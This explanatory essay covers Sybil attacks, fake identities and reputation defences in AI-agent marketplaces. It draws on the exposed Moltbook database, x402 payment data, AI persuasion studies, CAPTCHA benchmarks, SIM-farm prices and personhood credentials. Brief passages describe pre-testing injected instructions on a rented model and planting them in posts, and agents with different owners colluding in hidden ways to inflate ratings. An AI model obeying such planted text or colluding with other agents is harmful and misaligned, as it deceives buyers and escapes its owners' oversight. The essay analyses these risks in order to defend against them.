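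The investigators got these figures from a database that Moltbook had left open to anyone on the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers considered the exposure a more serious problem than the inflated numbers. The database contained the secret keys to every agent's account, including the accounts with the most karma. An attacker could therefore have taken over agents that others already trusted instead of creating identities and earning trust, and could also have edited existing posts, as Wiz did in a test. Moltbook closed the gaps within hours of hearing about them.

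Attackers were already using millions of fake accounts before AI agents. Facebook's SynchroTrap caught more than two million accounts in one month in 2013, and one campaign on Weibo used three million. But those accounts mostly repeated simple actions, such as liking a page or following someone. An account run by a language model can also argue, apologise and answer unexpected questions.

Moltbook had an average of 88 agents per owner, so the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of independent participants, and a post with 88 votes might have had the support of one person. The ratio isn't proof that anyone was cheating, because Moltbook invited people to bring agents and some may have brought many for harmless reasons. The average also can't be used to tell whether most owners had dozens of agents or a few had thousands.

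Sellers can also easily create many listings for services that agents buy. In a catalogue of services that accept x402 payments, Ling and colleagues found that 25,163 listings on the Base blockchain directed payments to only 811 distinct recipients. Two websites had produced 19,496 of the listings, apparently from templates, and had earned about $2,234 from them. An agent choosing a service from that catalogue would see far more listings than there were sellers.

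### When an attack pays

An attack is profitable if

V > n·c + g·a

where V is the value it brings in, n is the number of identities, c is the cost of each, g is the number of attack edges and a is the cost of each. The attacker's other expenses, such as computers and the risk of punishment, would go on the right-hand side as well.

When each fake account needs several real friends, cheaper attack edges (friendships with real users) save an attacker more than cheaper accounts. At 2015 prices, a fake account cost about 4 cents and a friendship with a real user about 2.6 cents. A thousand fakes with ten real friends each would have cost $40 for the accounts and $260 for the friendships. Halving the price of friendships would save the attacker $130, compared with $20 for halving the price of accounts.

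In the ERC-8004 registry, a reviewer doesn't need to know anyone, so g is zero. On Base, the median agent could reach a score of 90 for $0.0027. One extra sale at the median x402 price of $0.01 would bring in almost four times that cost, provided that a buyer acts on the score.

Under Anduin, nearly all of an attack's cost is payments to honest providers. In simulated attacks by Ramji and colleagues, reaching first place with the largest buyer cost $291. The attack would be profitable if the fake service took more than 2.3% of that buyer's 90-day spending and delivered nothing in return. For the 734 smallest buyers, the break-even share is about 74%, so an attacker who has to pay to reach first place would do best to target a few large buyers.

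Zhang and colleagues, who designed AgentValve, point out that an agent can put any amount at risk if it turns a single public reputation score directly into a payment decision. A fake rating costs the attacker the same whether the next customer spends one cent or $10,000.

So far the sums are mostly small. Ling and colleagues counted $44.1 million in x402 payments on Base over 280 days, but more than half of that value was fictitious. Only $187,861, or about $670 a day, demonstrably reached a service in the catalogue. Independent trade could have been as high as $20.3 million, because many recipients could not be identified. Larger purchases by agents would make attacks more attractive, but these payment records can't confirm that forecast.

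Attackers may also want something other than money. The XZ Utils attacker spent more than two years on a project that paid its maintainer nothing, because control of it offered a way into other people's computers. A buyer can cap what it spends on an unfamiliar service, but a project that accepts a stranger's code cannot cap the damage, since one malicious change can affect everyone who installs the software.

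### Cheaper attack edges

Language models could make attack edges easier to create by handling the conversation. The best evidence on how well they persuade people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments in which AI systems and people tried to influence strangers by text in 18,978 conversations.

The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, they moved people's opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, each participant could donate part of a £1 bonus. Talking to an AI system increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional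 fundraisers.

AI had this advantage because it delivered so much information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

A fake account that poses as a person has to slow down in the same way, since nobody can type 294 words in a second. Slowing down also made the AI seem more human to the people who rated it. At the slower speed, the dishonest seller's accounts would still be about as persuasive as a well-coached debater, which is more persuasive than anyone most attackers have had available. They could also hold thousands of conversations at once, far more than a debater could.

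The experiments didn't test whether AI can persuade people to befriend or endorse an account. The participants had agreed to take part, were paid and talked for a median of 14 minutes, whereas people can ignore a stranger's message. Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms can also require users to verify their accounts before contacting anyone.

Among the people reached for a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading may not matter for an ordinary attack edge, because a friend request stays accepted until somebody removes it. It matters more in systems where a link counts only while two people keep in touch.

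Even so, cheap conversation could do the most damage with links based on regular interaction. Researchers proposed counting only these links because attackers could so easily get ordinary friend requests accepted. If each friendship costs an attacker $2 a week in conversation, $100 a week maintains 50 friendships. If a program could do it for 2 cents, the same budget would maintain 5,000. These prices are hypothetical, but the protection does depend on conversation being expensive. Yu's suggestion of regular video calls may hold up better, and these experiments covered only text.

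Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. Accounts run by a language model can each write something different, which makes them hard to connect with a detector that looks for copied text. CopyCatch and similar methods can still use shared likes as a signal, because accounts that sell likes must like the same page whatever they write.

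If edges are payments and a rating counts dollars paid to honest providers, the seller has to pay those dollars however persuasive her agents are. She could still use the agents to persuade honest buyers to try her service, and under Anduin those buyers' payments would then raise its score at no cost to her.

### Signs that no longer mark a fake

Investigators used to become suspicious when one wallet funded many others, or when accounts made identical payments at regular intervals. Ling and colleagues explain that these signs are weaker evidence when the customers are AI agents. A company might run fifty agents, fund them all from one wallet and have each of them check the same weather service every minute for $0.001. The records would look as if the seller were buying from herself, even though the company is an ordinary customer.

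The remaining test is whether the money leaves the group. The weather service keeps what the company pays it. If a seller controls both a service and its buyers, the service will eventually send its income back to the wallet that funded the buyers. The seller can delay or disguise this transfer, but she has to make it to recover her money.

Owning many agents becomes a Sybil attack only when the agents pose as separate participants, for example when one owner's fifty agents each review the weather service as if they were separate customers. To detect this, a reputation system needs data on which agents have the same principal, meaning the person or organisation they act for.

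*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes open environments in which agents meet through public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. An organisation that sends its agents into one can control its own agents, but not the other parties' agents they deal with.

Agents built on the same model can also appear to collude when they are acting independently. If a thousand people ask such agents to find a good translation service, many of the agents may choose the same one on the same day. CopyCatch's example settings would flag twenty accounts that liked the same five pages within a week, and agents that share a model and instructions could match that pattern without communicating.

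Their agreement is also weaker evidence of quality. If n reviewers are equally reliable and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is ρ, the average of their ratings is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With fifty reviewers and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 8.5 reviewers, and with a correlation of 0.5 it is about two. These correlations are illustrative, and the real ones would depend on the models and the task. A system that counted fifty such agents as fifty independent opinions would be overconfident even if every one of them were honest.

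Shared models may also let an attacker test messages in advance. She can rent the model that Cara's agent uses and try messages in private until one works, which she couldn't do with Cara herself. That message may then work on thousands of other agents. Wiz raised a similar concern about Moltbook, where anyone who could edit posts could have planted instructions for the agents that read them. A message that worked on many agents would break the link between effort and attack edges that the older limits depend on, but how often a message that fools one agent also fools others still needs to be tested.

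An agent can also change while its name stays the same. Zhang and colleagues, in their proposal for distributed agent networks, observe that EigenTrust and similar methods assume fairly stable participants. If the seller replaces her agent's software after it has completed a thousand honest jobs, buyers will still see the old program's record. People can betray trust too, but an agent's owner may do so by accident, through a routine update that makes the agent worse at its job.

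Finally, agents may coordinate without a human organiser. If agents with different owners began to raise one another's ratings, they would be colluding even though none of their owners had chosen to. Tracing the agents' wallets would not expose this, because they would have no common funder. Reid and colleagues also list hidden communication between agents among the failures to prepare for.

### What defenders can do in return

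Attacks on agent markets leave unusually good records, because anyone can download the payments on a public blockchain. Outside researchers used these records to detect closed loops on Base without help from the companies involved. By contrast, only Facebook's staff could run SynchroTrap, because only they could see the logs. Attackers can also read the public records and study how others were caught, but they can't delete the records of their own payments.

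Platforms can also require proof of a transaction with each review, as Xiong and colleagues recommend for the ERC-8004 registry. This would prevent the cheapest attacks, but a seller could still buy from herself and review the purchase.

Other defences make the attacker wait. Anduin, for example, counts the days on which a buyer has paid a provider. An agent can make a thousand payments in a minute, but it needs as long as a person would to make payments on a thousand different days. Programs can wait easily, however, so this slows a patient attacker without deterring her. Even a simple limit on registrations would have helped on Moltbook, and Wiz recommended one along with identity checks.

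Defenders can automate as well. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes how the software company Datadog looks for malicious contributions among the nearly 10,000 pull requests it receives each week. Spending ten minutes on each by hand would take about 1,670 hours a week, or some 42 full-time reviewers. Many volunteer projects have only one maintainer, and a flood of plausible contributions is a burden on that person even if none is malicious.

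Small payments limit what an attacker can steal, but they also limit what a buyer can afford to spend on protection. A buyer can hold an agent's payment until an independent evaluator approves the work. Ramji and colleagues give $1 as an example of the minimum amount for such a service, a hundred times the median x402 payment.

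## Making identities costly or tying them to an owner

Graph methods and payment ratings limit what fake identities can do once they exist. A system can also charge for each identity at registration or allow each owner only one. But an owner can use the same identity many times. If the dishonest seller pays 10 cents for an identity and posts a hundred reviews with it, each review costs her a tenth of a cent. A registration charge therefore works best with a limit on how much each identity can do.

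### Computation, fees and deposits

Proof of work requires applicants to complete a computing task, which delays honest users and uses some electricity. Attackers must complete the same task, but they use faster machines. If the task takes an old phone one minute, a computer sixteen times as fast finishes in under four seconds and can register about 23,000 identities a day.

A fee, such as Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, favors people with more money instead of people with more hardware. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes a way for people to prove online that they are real, and adds that paid subscriptions don't stop the most profitable abuse. Some sites only check that a user has a valid credit card, and virtual cards can get around this check.

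With a deposit, honest users get their money back. Suppose a fake identity earns the attacker v, the deposit is D, and the chance that she loses it is q. The deposit deters her if

qD > v

If each fake identity earns $1 and the system catches one in ten, the deposit must exceed $10 to make cheating unprofitable. An honest user has to tie up the same $10, and loses 10 cents on average if the system wrongly punishes 1% of users. That deposit would seem far too large to someone buying web requests at one cent each. It also won't deter an attacker who saves an identity for one theft worth more than the deposit, or who can corrupt whoever settles disputes.

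Some blockchains give participants influence in proportion to the money they put up, instead of counting identities. Fifty accounts with $1 each then have the same influence as one account with $50, so splitting money across accounts gains nothing. The drawback is that the richest participants have the most influence.

### Human puzzles in 2026

CAPTCHAs take an honest user a few seconds to solve and shut out some people with poor eyesight. They never established that two accounts had different owners, since one person can solve any number of them. Software can now solve many of them too.

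In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* tested AI agents on twenty types of puzzle. People solved 93.3%, and every agent did far worse. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used the same twenty types in a new set of 4,000 puzzles. People solved 94.1%, and three commercial models solved between 49.4% and 69.2%. A small open model that the researchers trained for the task solved 71.7%. Before training, it solved only 11.4%, mostly because it rarely pressed the submit button.

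A site can't easily exploit the remaining gap between people and the trained model. If it required three correct answers in a row, and success on each were independent, about 83% of people and 37% of the model's attempts would pass. The site would turn away one honest person in six, while an attacker would need only about three attempts per account.

Checking how a visitor solves the puzzle works better. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models on ten types of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on clean pages, solving 90%. On the eight types where the test could also check for plausible clicks and drags, adding that check cut Claude's success rate from 88% to 23.8%, and the highest rate for any model was 45%. The checks were simulated, though, and nobody had trained the models to pass them.

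Neither study included the strongest current models, and the anecdotes about those models conflict. unwire.hk's *CAPTCHA 驗證機制面臨過時危機 OpenAI GPT-6 Astra 零失誤全通 48 關人機測試* (2026) reports that an OpenAI researcher posted a video of GPT-6 Astra clearing all 48 levels of a game that parodies CAPTCHAs. Schneier's *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026) quotes an account of a powerful Claude model that took so long to pick the odd shape out that the puzzle expired. A video chosen by the model's maker and a single failure are both weak evidence about typical performance.

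A CAPTCHA solver can be cheap without being perfect. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, put the cost of one AI solver at $2.40 per hundred puzzles. Attackers paid less in 2011, when a thousand solutions cost a few dollars, so AI did not create this weakness. A small open model run on the attacker's own computer might well cost less than $2.40 per hundred. CAPTCHAs make little sense in a registry of AI agents anyway, because the honest participants are also machines.

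### What a phone number costs

Many platforms ask new users to enter a code sent by text message. An honest user needs a phone and must give the platform a number that companies can use to track her, but an attacker can buy the code from a business that runs thousands of SIM cards.

The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of these prices in December 2025. It follows more than 500 platforms and draws on four large vendors at a time. These are its averages for one verification in the year to July 2025:

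| Country | Price | Platform, worldwide | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

At these prices the seller could verify fifty Amazon accounts for $6. The list price can understate the real cost, because codes don't always work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If a vendor charged for failures, each verified account would cost almost five times the list price at a 21% success rate.

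The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. A government can therefore raise an attacker's costs, but the attacker can usually register with a number from a cheaper country. This works less well on Telegram and WhatsApp, where other users can see the number's country. In the 30 days before national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram.

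One SIM card can be used on hundreds of platforms, which spreads its cost. In October 2025, police in Latvia raided a service that had 40,000 active SIM cards, according to The Hacker News (2025). CyberScoop reports that Europol has traced more than 49 million accounts to the service. That is about 1,200 accounts per active card, but the true number per card must be lower because police also seized hundreds of thousands of other cards. The raid and Russia's ban on registering accounts for other people both came after the year that the averages cover, so today's prices may differ.

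### Certificates and documents

An authority that checks every applicant can establish that two identities belong to different people, which Douceur showed participants can't do for themselves. The attacker then has to forge documents, borrow other people's or corrupt an official. Honest users have to spend time on the check, sometimes pay a fee, and leave a copy of their passport in a database that someone may steal.

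Remote identity checks have become easier to fool. A site may ask for a selfie with a matching driving licence, but *Personhood credentials* notes that AI tools can produce a realistic image of any person with a fake licence. Attackers can also buy photographs of real people holding up their passports. In the United States, a site can pay to check a licence against official records, but the service doesn't compare the applicant's face with the photograph on file.

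### One credential per person

The same proposal relies on AI being unable to turn up in person or break modern cryptography. A personhood credential certifies that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer checks people offline, and cryptography lets them use their credentials online. For example, a tax office could give each person with a tax number one credential and have no way of tracing its use.

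A typical design works like this. When Ana enrols, her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it in a sealed form without seeing it. When she joins a marketplace, her phone calculates

pseudonym = H(secret, name of the site)

where H is a hash function. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Here the claim is that a recognised issuer signed the secret behind this pseudonym.

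If Ana tries to open a second account at the marketplace, the formula gives the same pseudonym and the site refuses her. It gives an unrelated pseudonym on a forum, so the two sites can't match their records by comparing pseudonyms, even with the issuer's help. They can still match her email address, payment card or internet connection if she uses the same ones on both. She also can't return under a new pseudonym after a ban, which stops whitewashing but denies a fresh start to someone the site banned by mistake.

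The hard part is making sure nobody enrols twice. *Linking Souls to Humans* (2023) lists biometrics and a web of trust among the ways an issuer can check. World ID, a system in use today, scans each applicant's iris with a device called the Orb and compares the result with those of everyone already enrolled. As a system grows, so does the risk of wrongly rejecting a newcomer as a duplicate. If a scanner wrongly matched two people once in a billion comparisons, a newcomer would face a 1% risk of rejection in a system with ten million members and a 63% risk in one with a billion.

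Other systems do without biometrics. British Columbia has a Person Credential, which the 2024 proposal cites as a particularly relevant implementation. Idena requires all its users to solve picture puzzles within the same two minutes, which makes it hard for one person to validate two accounts. This is Douceur's simultaneous test with human attention as the scarce resource, and it fails if an AI model can solve the puzzles. At pseudonym parties, people gather at the same hour. Nobody can be in two places at once, so an attacker has to pay someone to attend for each extra identity.

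### When people sell or lend their credentials

Enrolment checks can't stop Ben from enrolling honestly and then renting his credential to the seller. The checks confirm that a real person enrolled, but not that the same person is using the account. If fifty people do this, the seller has fifty Sybil identities that all pass the checks.

The supply of credentials is still limited, because an attacker can't create them with a program and can get only as many as people are willing to part with. If 1% of ten million holders would sell, an attacker could get 100,000 credentials. That limit is strict for a large country's election but hardly matters in a marketplace where fifty reviews make a shop look popular.

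The privacy protection also makes the trade cheaper, because Ben has a separate pseudonym on every site. He can rent out the ones for sites he never uses and keep the rest, much as a SIM farm earns money from one card on hundreds of platforms. No site can see that he is doing this elsewhere. An issuer could lock the secret inside his phone and require a fresh face scan for each login, but Ben could still log in for the seller whenever she paid him. Stricter checks also burden honest people who share devices or need a relative's help.

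### Ten thousand agents with one owner

Proof of personhood doesn't suit a company with ten thousand legitimate AI agents. Rejecting all but one would stop useful work, but accepting them all would give the company ten thousand votes. A reputation system can instead admit every agent and cap each principal's total influence. On Moltbook, such a cap would have left one vote for every 88 agents.

Suppose one company's ten thousand agents all rate a translation service 100, and 99 people, who have one agent each, rate it 60. The average rating is 99.6 if every agent counts once, but 60.4 if every owner counts once.

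Counting each principal once does ignore the company's greater experience. A system could let influence grow more slowly than the number of agents, for example with its square root. But every rule of this kind rewards an owner who splits up. If m agents under one principal count as mᵝ votes, with β between 0 and 1, dividing them among k shell companies multiplies their votes by k¹⁻ᵝ:

| Rule | Votes with 10,000 agents in one company | Votes with the agents split among 100 companies |
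|---|---|---|
| One vote per principal (β = 0) | 1 | 100 |
| Square root (β = 0.5) | 100 | 1,000 |
| One vote per agent (β = 1) | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last rule makes splitting pointless but does not stop an owner from adding agents. Under the other two, the protection depends on how much a new principal costs. If registering a company costs $100, the 99 extra companies cost $9,900, or $100 per extra vote under the first rule and $11 under the second.

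All of this requires a way to tell which agents share an owner. Reid and colleagues count agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. One proposal is Web Bot Auth, promoted by the internet company Cloudflare and Browserbase, which runs browsers for AI agents. According to @IT's *AIエージェント時代、CAPTCHAは消えるのか？* (2026), an agent presents signed identity information, and the website can verify who issued it. This helps a site distinguish a known provider's agents from anonymous bots. But a provider may have thousands of customers, so to enforce a cap per principal, a site would also need the provider to disclose which of its agents work for the same customer.

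Personhood credentials could supply that link without naming anyone. Ana's phone would sign a certificate for each of her agents under her pseudonym for that site, and the site would group those agents together. A company could sign with a registered business certificate, which would also let an injured customer identify whom to sue. A person who owns several companies would still have several votes unless the certificate named their owners.

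### Privacy, exclusion and control

Linking agents to owners exposes what the owners do. A competitor who could see which data a company's agents buy might guess its plans. Giving each owner a different pseudonym on each site reduces this risk, but a pseudonym alone doesn't make anyone accountable for a large fraud. A compromise is to leave the owner's legal name with a third party that reveals it only after a formal dispute. Everyone has to trust that third party, and a government can order it to open its files. For one-cent purchases, a site may need only the pseudonym, since it can ban all the agents linked to it.

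Some people have no documents, live far from an enrolment office or refuse to have their eyes scanned. The usual solution, which is only partial, is to recognise several issuers that use different methods. Each issuer can check only its own records, so a site that accepts five issuers may let one person hold five accounts. That limit is still useful for reviews, because five accounts do far less damage than fifty thousand. An election would need a single register or some way for issuers to compare applicants.

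An issuer also gains power over everyone who needs its credential. It can refuse people it dislikes and create credentials for people who don't exist. If there are several issuers, a person refused by one can apply to another. Publishing the number of credentials would expose an issuer that had handed out 12 million in a country of 10 million adults, but not one that had added 100,000 fakes to nine million real ones. Web Bot Auth raises a similar concern, since large sites could block a small developer's agents if they don't recognise its provider. Browserbase and Cloudflare have a commercial interest in which providers count as trusted.

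### How identity checks and graph methods complement each other

Suppose each identity costs c, each attack edge costs a, and a graph method such as SybilLimit admits about ten fakes per attack edge. A thousand fakes then cost the attacker

1,000c + 100a

An attacker who needed 1,000 fake identities and 100 friendships linking them to real users would pay about $103 if each identity required a 10-cent phone check and each friendship cost 2.6 cents. If each identity instead required a credential that cost $20 to rent, the total would be about $20,000, even though the friendships would still be nearly worthless as evidence. If the phone check stayed at 10 cents but each friendship cost $100 because people vouched only for those they knew well, the total would be about $10,100. The $20 and $100 are invented, but they illustrate how either defence can make up for weakness in the other.

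Identity checks can also provide the trust seeds that graph methods need. At $5 per careful check, verifying 100 seeds would cost $500, compared with $5 million for verifying a million users. The graph method extends trust from those 100 people to everyone else. An issuer can also use a web of trust to look for people who have enrolled before. But the two methods must not depend entirely on each other. If an issuer accepted everyone a graph method rated as trustworthy, and that method took its seeds from the people the issuer had accepted, one early mistake could spread through both.

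Identity checks don't prevent collusion between real owners. Two companies that agreed to promote each other's agents would each stay within their caps, and detecting them requires a record of who rated whom and when. Knowing the owners makes that record easier to analyze, because a system can merge each owner's agents into one node before searching for collusion. Merging avoids false alarms when one company runs ten thousand agents on the same schedule, and repeated praise between two owners still shows up as possible collusion.
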